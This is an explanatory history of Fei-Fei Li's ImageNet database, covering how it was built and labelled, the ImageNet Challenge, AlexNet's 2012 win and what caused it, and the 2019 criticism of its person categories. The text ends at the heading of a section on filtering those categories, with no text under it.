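# Fei-Fei Li, ImageNet and the rise of deep learning at the Stanford AI Lab

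## Building ImageNet at Princeton and moving it to Stanford, 2007–2010

ImageNet is a database of photographs, each labelled with the name of something it shows. Computer scientists use it to train and compare programs that recognise objects. By October 2013 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to History of Information's *ImageNet, an Image Database and Ontology*. Fei-Fei Li began the project at Princeton in 2007 and took it to Stanford in 2009. A yearly contest on part of the database started in 2010. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns its settings from examples. Its success shifted computer vision towards neural networks.

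Li was born in Beijing in 1976 and finished her doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2005. She first taught at the University of Illinois, then joined Princeton in January 2007 and Stanford in 2009. She directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) from 2013 to 2018, became co-director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and then co-founded World Labs, a company whose AI models generate and simulate three-dimensional spaces. On September 28, 2026, the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. The deal closed on November 13, according to AMD's filing with the US securities regulator, cited by Kwon (2026) in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료*. Li is now AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, according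 to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

### Labelled pictures, and how few of them there were

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a name, such as "cat". Nobody has managed to write down good rules for what a cat looks like in pixels. So researchers collect pictures that people have already named, and let an algorithm adjust the classifier until its answers match those names. The pictures are the training data and the names are the labels.

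Researchers care most about how the classifier does on pictures it hasn't seen, so they hold some back for a test. A classifier can score very well in training and badly on the test. If every dog in the training data stands on grass, for instance, the program may have learned to detect grass. Researchers call this overfitting, and it gets worse when a flexible program has few examples to learn from.

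In 2007, labeled images were scarce. Caltech 101, a standard collection, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories. Li had built it as a graduate student, checking image-search results herself over a few months, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. PASCAL VOC, the European collection behind the field's main contest, covered 20 object classes. LabelMe and Lotus Hill included careful outlines of the objects in each picture, but each had only around 200 categories.

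Larger collections had other faults, which Deng, Dong and colleagues described in *ImageNet*, the 2009 paper that introduced the database. TinyImage had 80 million pictures, but each was only 32 by 32 pixels, and perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of the images in a category were correct. The ESP game collected millions of labels from pairs of online players, who scored when they typed the same word for a picture. Players in a hurry typed "bird" and hardly ever "sparrow", and a label such as "bank" could mean a riverbank or a building. Most of the labels were also not public.

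Few people wanted to fix this, because building a dataset did little for a career. Olga Russakovsky, who later worked on ImageNet as a Stanford graduate student, told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models" (*In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, 2025).

### Li's case for data

Li's argument started from overfitting. A classifier that fails because it has seen too little variety can be improved with a better algorithm or with more varied data, and almost everyone was working on algorithms. She also drew an analogy with children, who can name a thing at a glance only after years of looking at things. This was a change of emphasis for her, since her research at Caltech had dealt with one-shot learning, the attempt to learn a category from one or a handful of examples. But she had also learned from the Caltech 101 dataset that algorithms tended to do better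 on larger and more varied collections. To decide how large the new collection should be, she used as a guide the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that a person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of object.

*Where have we been?*, a history of the project that Li and Jia Deng presented in 2017, describes the aim as a shift of focus from modelling to data. The 2009 paper states the aim less clearly, since its opening covers indexing, searching and organising the internet's pictures as well as recognising objects. Deng, who was Li's doctoral student and the paper's first author, told Schwarz that many computer scientists at the time cared about data for search and retrieval, and that using it to build artificial intelligence was "a very bold hypothesis".

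Some colleagues thought the project was a poor career move, while others doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many images, given how badly they performed on a few classes. The best-known details come from Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, which she wrote long after she had been proved right. She recalls a mentor telling her in 2007, "I think you've taken this idea way too far," and says her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". Russakovsky and Deng give similar accounts, but both worked on the project, and Russakovsky joined only after the move to Stanford.

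Li has said that all her applications for federal funding for ImageNet failed. The acknowledgements of the 2009 paper give this some support, since they credit her only with research grants from Microsoft and Google. The one National Science Foundation grant belongs to Kai Li (no relation), a senior Princeton professor of computer systems who backed the project when few others did.

### Choosing the categories

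Li needed a list of every kind of thing before she could collect photographs of them. She found one through the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had the office next to hers at Princeton and had spent twenty years working on WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller began in 1985. Miller thought that the mind stores words in a network of meanings, with "house" close to "dwelling", and WordNet arranges its words the same way.

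WordNet's basic unit is the synset, short for "synonym set", which groups all the words for one concept with a short definition, or gloss. A word with two meanings belongs to two synsets, so the different meanings of "bank" are already separate before any pictures are added. "Is a" relations link the synsets in a hierarchy. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up through carnivore to mammal. WordNet had about 80,000 noun synsets, and Li's plan, which gave ImageNet its name, was to add 500 to 1,000 good photographs to as many of them as possible.

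Borrowing WordNet's list of nouns saved years of argument about what the categories should be. It also meant adopting another project's choices, which were made for words rather than pictures, and WordNet's nouns for people included many insults.

### Collecting the candidates

The team searched for each synset's synonyms on several image search engines, which a 2009 poster on the ImageNet site lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, and Deng and colleagues used an estimate that about one result in ten was correct. The team therefore needed many more queries to collect 500 to 1,000 good images per synset.

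The team collected candidate images by expanding its search queries in two ways. First, it added a word from a parent synset whenever that word also appeared in the gloss. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the team searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". Second, it used WordNets in other languages to translate the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, which brought in pictures from other parts of the web. After the team removed duplicates, a synset had more than 10,000 candidates on average.

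Most of those were wrong, and somebody had to look at them. Li and Deng recount three attempts. The first was to hire Princeton undergraduates, and their arithmetic shows why it failed. Take 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidates each, let three people check every picture, and suppose that a person can judge two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years.

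The work would take one person 19 years without sleep. It could be divided evenly, so a hundred people working the same way would need about ten weeks, but the project didn't have a hundred people.

The second attempt was to let an algorithm do part of the sorting. Li and Deng dropped it because a dataset filtered by a machine can be only as good as the best algorithm of its day. Pictures that the algorithm cannot recognise never get in, and a better algorithm would need to learn from those pictures.

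The third was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where the team could hire as many people as it could afford, for only as long as it needed them. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

Accounts differ on when this labelling began. Li and Deng's history dates the Mechanical Turk work to 2007–2010. History of Data Science's *ImageNet a pioneering vision for computers* puts the database at zero images in July 2008, three million that December and more than 11 million in April 2010. The 2008 date is probably right for the database itself. The later account's figures fit the 3.2 million images in the 2009 paper and the 12 million in slides from an early contest, posted on the ImageNet site. Li reached Princeton only in January 2007, and the two failed attempts must have taken some of the time before July 2008. The "2007" in the history then refers either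 to early trials on Mechanical Turk or to the start of the whole project. Three million accepted images in the five months from July 2008 comes to around 20,000 a day.

### The vote

Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object. The team wanted variety, so it asked workers to accept pictures even if the object was partly hidden, appeared more than once, or was in a cluttered scene.

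Workers make mistakes, and some ignore instructions. Even careful workers disagree, especially when the categories are finer. Deng and colleagues show three photographs that six workers judged as showing a "Burmese cat" or not. All six accepted one picture, four accepted another, and three accepted the third.

So several people had to vote on each picture, but how many? Five votes on every candidate would waste money on easy categories, and two would let errors into hard ones. The team's answer was to measure the difficulty of each synset first. It drew a random sample of the synset's candidates and had at least ten people vote on each. From these votes it worked out how far a smaller number of votes could be trusted, and wrote the result into a table for that synset. These are the figures for two of them, where "confidence" means the probability that the picture really belongs:

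| Yes votes | No votes | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

For the remaining candidates, the team kept asking for votes until the confidence reached a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the first worker says yes to a new candidate picture for "cat". Confidence is then 0.85, which is too low, so a second worker looks. Another yes raises it to 0.97, and the picture is accepted. For "Burmese cat", the same two votes give only 0.83. A third yes raises confidence to 0.90, which is still too low, so a fourth worker has to look. If the third worker says no instead, confidence drops to 0.68, about where it stood after the first yes.

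Rejecting a picture also takes longer for "Burmese cat" than for "cat". After a single no vote, there is still a 23 per cent chance that the picture shows a Burmese cat, compared with 7 per cent for a cat, which makes sense if many workers don't know what a Burmese cat looks like.

The number of people who checked each image varied, and much of the labour went into pictures that were rejected. At 10,000 candidates per synset, the categories in the 2009 paper started with over 50 million pictures and kept 3.2 million, roughly one in sixteen. Understanding AI reports that three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final database, which may be about right as an average for the accepted pictures.

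Adding votes can't correct a mistake that most workers share. The table's standard for a correct label is the vote of ten or more people from the same marketplace, so if most of them mistake some other brown cat for a Burmese, the table will record high confidence in a wrong label. The workers also answered yes or no to one suggested name and never chose among several, which affects how accurate the labels are.

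The 2009 poster measures disagreement over a picture by the entropy of its votes, d = −(f log f + (1 − f) log(1 − f)), where f is the share of yes votes and the logarithm has base 2. Ten identical votes give 0, eight yes votes out of ten give 0.72, three give 0.88, and an even split gives 1. The average over a synset shows how easily people can recognize the category by eye. The synsets with the least disagreement tended to be what psychologists call basic-level categories, the everyday ones such as "bird" that people name first. For some synsets no picture won a majority, which the team took as a sign that the concept cannot be shown in a photograph.

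### The 2009 paper

Deng and colleagues presented the database while it was still growing. It had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets, from twelve branches of the hierarchy: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. There were 147 categories of dog. Over half the synsets had more than 500 images, while about a fifth had very few, either because such images were scarce on the web ("vespertilian bat") or because a picture can hardly show whether the label applies ("two-year-old horse"). A separate group checked a sample and found 99.7 per cent of the labels correct.

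The paper tests the variety of pictures in a category by averaging them into one image and measuring its compressed file size. The more the pictures differ, the closer the average comes to a grey blur, which compresses into a smaller file than a sharp image. For the animals the paper compares, including the panda and the okapi, ImageNet's average images made smaller files than Caltech 101's.

The recognition experiments bear more directly on Li's argument. The team took 16 kinds of animal that ImageNet shared with Caltech 256, a successor to Caltech 101, and tried to identify the animals in Caltech's pictures by finding similar pictures in ImageNet. The crudest method shrank every picture to a thumbnail, found the 100 nearest matches pixel by pixel and chose the most common label among them. It did better with the cleaned images than with the raw search results. Another method, which compared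 small local features of the full-size pictures, did much better still. Limiting it to 100 images per category made it worse, so quantity helped, as Li had predicted, but it still beat the thumbnail method using the whole collection. In the paper's results, a better way of representing pictures improved recognition more than adding pictures did, though it required full-size pictures.

Another experiment used the hierarchy. To decide whether a picture showed a dog, the program also ran its classifiers for German shepherd, English terrier and every other kind of dog, and took the highest score. This beat a single "dog" classifier at nearly every level of the hierarchy and required no extra training. A last experiment tried to draw boxes around objects in 22 categories, but with low precision. None of the experiments used a neural network.

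The paper set a target of about 50 million images in some 50,000 synsets within two more years. ImageNet stopped at less than a third of the images and under half of the synsets, but it was still far larger than any comparable clean collection.

The 2009 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in Miami accepted the paper as a poster, so the researchers stood beside a large printed summary and talked to whoever stopped. In her memoir, Li recalls that the conference "relegated" ImageNet to the poster session and calls the experience "anticlimactic". Posters are an ordinary way to present accepted work, but the database did get little attention in its first couple of years.

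### From Princeton to Stanford

The 2009 paper lists all six of its authors at Princeton's computer science department. Li moved to Stanford that year with several of her students. Her slides from the following spring, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010), list her and the graduate student Hao Su at Stanford and Jia Deng at "Princeton/Stanford". Kai Li, whom the slides name as co-leader of the project, stayed at Princeton, as did the students Wei Dong and Zhe Wang. Fellbaum, listed among the project's "WordNet friends", also stayed. Two new students had joined at Stanford, and Alex Berg of Columbia University was to run the contest.

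ImageNet moved to Li's research group at Stanford, the Stanford Vision Lab, one of the groups that AI professors run within the Stanford AI Lab (SAIL). SAIL therefore acquired ImageNet by hiring Li, when the collection method was already settled and millions of images were in place. Li did not become SAIL's director until 2013, the year after AlexNet's win.

The project did shift toward Stanford, though. Li and Deng list twelve contributors to the contest, and eight of them, including Russakovsky, were at Stanford. Three, including Berg, were at the University of North Carolina by then, and Deng had become a professor at Michigan.

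## The ImageNet Challenge and the 2012 breakthrough

ImageNet drew little attention when it came out, so Li turned part of it into a contest. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge ran every year from 2010 to 2017, at first alongside the PASCAL VOC contest that had inspired it. The organisers published labelled photographs for training and unlabelled ones for testing. Each team trained a program on the labelled photographs, ran it on the unlabelled ones and sent the answers to the organisers' server. The test photographs were new, so nobody could look up their labels in ImageNet. The organisers later released the test labels for 2010 but kept those for later years hidden.

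The contest used 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, so the list could not include both "dog" and a breed of dog. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that the first list was drawn at random from ImageNet's synsets, excluding obscure ones. In 2011 the organisers changed 321 categories, dropping ones such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear edges to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and did not change the list after that. The 2012 version had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 labelled images for teams to check their progress, and 100,000 test images, compared with about 20,000 images in PASCAL VOC in 2010.

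The only task in the first year was classification, which meant naming the object in the picture. Localization, added in 2011, also required a box around one example of the object. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half the area the two covered together. For example, if both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is 30 pixels to the side of the other, they share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover, and the answer passes. At 40 pixels, they share 6,000 of 14,000, and it fails.

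The challenge added object detection, a harder task, in 2013. Programs had to find every example of 200 kinds of object in a picture, and they lost marks for missing objects, reporting objects that weren't there, or drawing more than one box around the same object. The challenge added a video version of the task in 2015.

### Five guesses

The contest's best-known measure is the top-5 error. A program gave five guesses for each picture, and the picture counted as a mistake only if all five were wrong. Write Cᵢ for the label of picture i, and cᵢⱼ for the program's j-th guess. Let d be 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. For N test pictures,

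error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

The minimum over the five guesses is 0 if any of them is right. Suppose four test pictures are labelled "strawberry", "red fox", "water bottle" and "hook". The program gets the strawberry on its second guess, the fox on its first and the water bottle on its fourth, but none of its five guesses for the last picture is "hook". The four minimums are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the top-5 error is 25 per cent. The top-1 error, which counts only first guesses, is 75 per cent.

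The organisers allowed five guesses because each picture had only one label. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, and a picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. With a single guess, a program could be marked wrong for correctly naming the apple. The organisers also tried top-1 error and a measure that penalised confusing two dogs less than confusing a dog with a container ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

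Picking five categories at random gives an error of 99.5 per cent, which is exactly what one entry scored in 2014.

### Hand-designed features, 2010 and 2011

The early winning programs worked in two stages. First, they turned each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, using rules that researchers had written. The main rule, called SIFT, describes a small patch of a picture by the directions in which its brightness changes. Then, for each category, a linear classifier multiplied each feature by a weight learned from the labelled pictures and added up the results. The program chose the categories with the highest totals.

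A team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with an error of 28.2 per cent, combining SIFT with a second feature that describes texture. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8 per cent. Its method, the Fisher vector, records how the patches in a picture differ from those in pictures generally. This produced lists of numbers so long that the team had to compress them.

Eleven teams entered the ImageNet Challenge in 2010, and only four entered in 2011. Li writes in her memoir, as quoted by Understanding AI, "If ImageNet was a bet, it was time to start wondering if we'd lost."

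### AlexNet

In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered under the name SuperVision. Its members were Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Their program, now known as AlexNet, learned its own features from raw pixel colours.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network of eight layers with 60 million adjustable weights. The first five layers are convolutional. Each filter in the first layer covers a square of 11 by 11 pixels and has 363 weights, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The program places the filter on one corner of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight over it and adds up the products, then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats. The total is large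 where the picture resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge at a certain angle or a blob of colour.

The layer has 96 such filters, so it needs about 35,000 weights to produce its 290,400 outputs. It would need about 44 billion if it had a separate weight from every input to every output. Reusing the filters also lets the layer detect an edge anywhere in a picture after learning it in one corner.

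Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges and then to larger patterns. After three of the convolutional layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. Each unit in the last three layers connects to every unit in the layer before it, and the final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

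Training starts from random weights. The program processes 128 pictures at a time, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. This calculation, called backpropagation, runs backwards from the last layer. AlexNet went through the training set about 90 times, for roughly 900,000 rounds of adjustment.

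Part of the difficulty was speed. Older networks passed each unit's total through a curve such as tanh, which flattens out for large values. At an input of 3, its slope is about 0.01, so the weights behind that unit hardly move. AlexNet used rectified linear units instead, which follow

f(x) = max(0, x)

and have a slope of 1 for every positive input. In a test on a smaller network, this reached the same training error six times faster than tanh.

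The team also trained the network on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were made for video games and do many small calculations at once. The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team split it across two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

Overfitting was the other difficulty, since even 1.2 million pictures were too few for 60 million weights. The team cropped random 224 by 224 pixel squares from 256 by 256 pixel pictures and mirrored half of them, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. It also varied the colours to imitate changes in the light. The team also used dropout, a method Hinton's group had just introduced, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers for each training picture. This kept each unit from depending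 on particular other units, so it had to learn something useful in many combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the training time.

A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2 per cent. Averaging five of them gave 16.4 per cent, the team's result using only the training data the organisers provided. Adding two networks first trained on all of ImageNet, then about 15 million pictures, lowered the error to 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2 per cent. Luck in the choice of test pictures can't explain the gap. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test set thousands of times and, with 99.9 per cent confidence, put AlexNet's error between 16.0 and 16.8 per cent and the runner-up's between 25.7 and 26.7 per cent.

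AlexNet still made plenty of mistakes. The first guess of the five-network version was wrong for 38.1 per cent of the pictures.

### After 2012

Li had thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". She had planned to skip the October workshop in Florence where Krizhevsky would present the result, but flew from California once she saw the score. Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits two decades earlier, stood up after the talk and called AlexNet a turning point in the history of computer vision. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton and his two students.

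Other teams in the contest switched to convolutional networks almost at once. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the great majority used them. By 2014 nearly all did. Oxford's team cut its error rate from 27.0 per cent with Fisher vectors in 2012 to 7.3 per cent with a convolutional network in 2014, on the same test images. The switch took slightly longer in object detection, where the University of Amsterdam won in 2013 with hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores.

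The table gives the winning classification errors on the provided data and the number of entries across all tasks. The later errors and the entry numbers come from the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 15 |
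| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet), Toronto | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, China's Ministry of Public Security | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | WMW, Momenta and Oxford | 2.3% | 115 |

The categories changed before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. From 2012 on, the contests used the same pictures, and the error fell to about a seventh of AlexNet's. Much of that drop came from deeper networks. Oxford's networks had up to 19 layers in 2014, and ResNet had up to 152.

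By 2017 there was little room left for improvement in classification. The first and second entries were 0.23 percentage points apart, or about 230 pictures out of 100,000, and errors had been below one estimate of human error since 2015. Alex Berg, one of the organisers, has said they tried to retire part of the contest as early as 2014, but companies including Google and Facebook wanted to keep a common benchmark. The page for the final workshop, ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), turned to unanswered questions such as vision for robots. On July 26 that year, ImageNet (2017) announced that Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, would host the localization, detection and video contests from then on. Detection systems still needed much improvement, as the best had an average precision of 73 per cent, a score lowered by both missed objects and false alarms.

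### What caused the 2012 result

In 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient", a labelled dataset finally big enough to show what neural networks could do. Li has been more modest, describing 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing first came together.

The 2012 contest is good evidence that data alone wasn't enough. The five other teams had the same training pictures as AlexNet, and their errors ran from 26.2 to 34.5 per cent. More pictures wouldn't have closed the gap either. On a larger part of ImageNet, with 8.9 million pictures in 10,184 categories, AlexNet with one extra layer had a top-5 error of 40.9 per cent. The best published result by anyone else was an error of 60.9 per cent.

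Convolutional networks trained on GPUs were already breaking records on small datasets before AlexNet's success on ImageNet in 2012. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, used graphics cards to train such networks in days instead of months. They had the best published results on three standard collections, with error rates of 0.35 per cent on handwritten digits, 2.53 per cent on photographs of small objects and 19.51 per cent on tiny colour pictures in ten categories. Their networks used tanh units instead of AlexNet's rectified linear units, and no dropout, so neither of AlexNet's best-known training methods was needed to make a deep network work.

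The same group, based in Switzerland, then won a traffic-sign contest in August 2011, more than a year before Florence. Its error was 0.56 per cent, compared with 1.19 per cent for people, according to Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The best method without a neural network made six times as many mistakes as the group's entry. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Schmidhuber counted eight international contests that his team won between 2009 and 2012. He led the group and has an obvious interest in who gets the credit, but the dates and scores support his account. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite the Swiss work and describe their own design as somewhat similar to one of its networks.

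Traffic signs are an easier subject than the whole visible world, and Schmidhuber claims only that by 2011 deep networks could rival small children in "limited visual domains". The photographs of small objects show why more varied data mattered. The training set had only five different objects per category. The network made no mistakes on it within a few passes, but without extra tricks it got 7.86 per cent of the test pictures wrong. Cireşan and colleagues blamed the training set's lack of variety, which was Li's argument from 2007. AlexNet would have had the same trouble on a larger scale. Even with ImageNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that without the cropped and mirrored copies they would have had to use a much smaller network.

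GPUs were probably just as essential. According to Understanding AI, they were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if they were only a hundred times faster, five days of training on GPUs would take more than a year on an ordinary processor, and researchers have to train a network many times before they get the design right.

The training methods are harder to weigh because the paper reports separate tests for only some of them. Using two graphics cards and a wider network lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points. Scaling each unit's output by the activity of its neighbours lowered it by another 1.2, and letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap by 0.3. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two points. Each of these effects is much smaller than the ten-point lead. Dropout may have mattered more, since the network overfitted badly without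 it, but the paper gives no error rate for that case.

Later work suggests that more data keeps helping, but at a falling rate. Li and Deng quote a 2017 study by Chen Sun and colleagues, who found that performance on vision tasks rises linearly with the order of magnitude of the training data, so going from one million pictures to ten million helps about as much as going from ten million to a hundred million. AlexNet's results roughly fit this pattern. Training first on 15 million pictures, with an extra layer, lowered a single network's error rate from 18.2 to 16.6 per cent, a small improvement for more than ten times the data.

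Russakovsky and colleagues made a similar comparison for detection, where the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 per cent between 2013 and 2014. They ran 2013 methods on the larger 2014 training set and found a gain of three to four points. The Amsterdam team's improvements to its own method added nearly six points with the same data. Most of the rise therefore came from better methods.

ImageNet also proved useful for pre-training, which its makers hadn't planned. A network trained on the Challenge's pictures learns filters for edges, textures and shapes that are useful for other tasks, so researchers can train it further on a much smaller dataset. Adding the classification pictures to the detection training set raised Amsterdam's 2014 score from 32.0 to 35.4 per cent, and NEC's 2013 score from 19.6 to 20.9. A Berkeley system called R-CNN, built on a network pre-trained in this way, reached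 31.4 per cent with the 2013 data, well above that year's winner, though its method was different too. Li and Deng noted in 2017 that most researchers still pre-trained on the contest's subset of about one million images, out of the 15 million available.

Deep learning already worked on narrower problems, so it is hard to say that ImageNet caused it to work. ImageNet made a network of AlexNet's size worth training on ordinary photographs. It also provided a test that computer vision researchers had accepted before they knew who would win, and I suspect this is why they changed their minds about deep learning so fast.

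### Deep learning at SAIL under Li

Andrew Ng's group at the Stanford AI Lab was training neural networks on GPUs in 2009, the year Li arrived with ImageNet, but a University of Toronto team combined the two. After 2012, Li's group took up convolutional networks to do more than name objects in images.

Li and one of her doctoral students, Andrej Karpathy, developed a system for captioning pictures, published in 2015. It first learned from captioned photographs which words went with which parts of a picture, although nobody had marked the parts. It processed the pictures with a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet. A second, recurrent network then produced the caption one word at a time, based on the picture and the words so far.

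A caption such as "A lady in pink dress is skiing" leaves out nearly everything else in the photograph. Li and Deng illustrate what was still missing with a picture of a man weighing himself while another man secretly steps on the scale and people nearby laugh. A program that finds the people, the scale and the room still can't explain the joke, which depends on who is standing on what and on the fact that a foot on the scale raises the reading.

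In 2016, Li's group published Visual Genome, a dataset meant to supply some of this. It has 108,249 images with 4.2 million descriptions, about 39 per image, and 1.8 million questions with answers. It also records 1.5 million relationships between objects, such as "woman, wear, coat". Like ImageNet, it links its terms to WordNet's synsets. Each image has about 13 labelled objects, compared with fewer than three in the Challenge's detection images. Researchers used Visual Genome to train systems that describe many regions of an image, answer questions about it or predict how its objects are related.

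In early 2015, Li and Karpathy also started CS231n, a Stanford course on convolutional networks for visual recognition. Students wrote the main parts of a network themselves, including backpropagation. The course notes were free online, so people outside Stanford learned the subject from them too.

Universities can't easily repeat work like AlexNet at today's scale, and Li has made this a public cause. She told Nuwer (2026), in the interview *Fei-Fei Li*, that computing power, data and talent were all "rapidly being concentrated in private sectors", while US federal spending on science hadn't grown for many years. She thinks private investment is good for innovation, but "not sustainable in the long term", because companies depend on basic research and the people universities train. She also wants more money for science teaching in schools, partly because limits on immigration make it harder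 to rely on talent from abroad.

The Challenge's history only partly supports her. Companies led the winning teams in 2010 and 2011, before teams used neural networks, and company grants helped pay for ImageNet. But in 2012 a professor and two students beat every other team with two gaming graphics cards and a free dataset, and a university group today has no comparable way to compete with the largest companies' models. Since the interview, in June 2026, Li has joined AMD, which makes the chips that universities are short of.

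## Criticism and filtering of the categories of people, 2019–2021

Only three of the Challenge's 1,000 categories were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet database had 2,832 such categories. They formed the person subtree, the part of the WordNet hierarchy under "person", and contained almost 1.2 million photographs, about 8 per cent of the database. Some had neutral names, such as "nurse" and "trumpeter", but others were slurs or judgements of character, such as "loser", "snob" and "kleptomaniac". The photographs showed real people who had never agreed to be included.

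### How insults became labels

ImageNet took its category names from WordNet, which includes insults. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed every synset whose definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Li, Deng and Russakovsky, re-examined the person subtree in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) and found that the first filter had missed many offensive synsets. It had also missed judgements of character, such as "snob", because their definitions need not contain any of those four words.

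Search engines then supplied pictures even for categories that can't be recognized in a photograph, such as "philanthropist". They usually returned the most distinctive pictures. For example, most of those for "Bahamian" showed people in a traditional costume that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

The Mechanical Turk workers should have rejected such pictures, but people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing. Kaiyu Yang, the Princeton graduate student and first author of the paper, said in *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* (Sharlach, 2020) that workers "feel pressured to select some images" and tend to pick stereotypical ones. The voting procedure required more agreement for harder categories, but with thousands of candidates, a few such pictures were still likely to pass.

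### "Excavating AI" and ImageNet Roulette

The scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought these labels to public attention in September 2019. In *Excavating AI*, they describe a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a woman asleep on an aeroplane labelled "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac".

Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones would not easily fix the categories of people. A classifier can learn "apple" because apples look alike, but it can learn "debtor" in the same way only if debtors look alike too. Crawford and Paglen compare this assumption to physiognomy, the discredited belief that a person's face and body reveal their character. They also argue that no set of labels for people can be neutral, because somebody always has to decide which kinds of people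 exist and who belongs to each.

They also objected to how the ImageNet team got its pictures. The team had taken selfies and holiday photographs from search engines without the owners' knowledge, then labelled them and passed them on to other researchers.

Their website, ImageNet Roulette, let people try the labels on themselves. The program found the faces in an uploaded photograph and labelled each one using a neural network trained only on the person subtree. Many of the labels were insulting, and others made no sense. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls it "a provocation", and it worked as one. It is weaker evidence about AI systems in use because, as Crawford and Paglen acknowledge, most researchers used ImageNet to recognise objects. The network also had to put every face in one of the person categories, however poorly it fit.

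ImageNet's makers had been working on the problem since September 2018, and in January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the Challenge subset. Crawford and Paglen noticed the photographs of people disappearing, but the only explanation on the site was that it was under maintenance. The team submitted its paper for review in August and published a summary on September 17, two days before the date on "Excavating AI". ImageNet Roulette therefore can't have caused the project, though it may have affected when the team announced it.

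### Filtering 2,832 kinds of people

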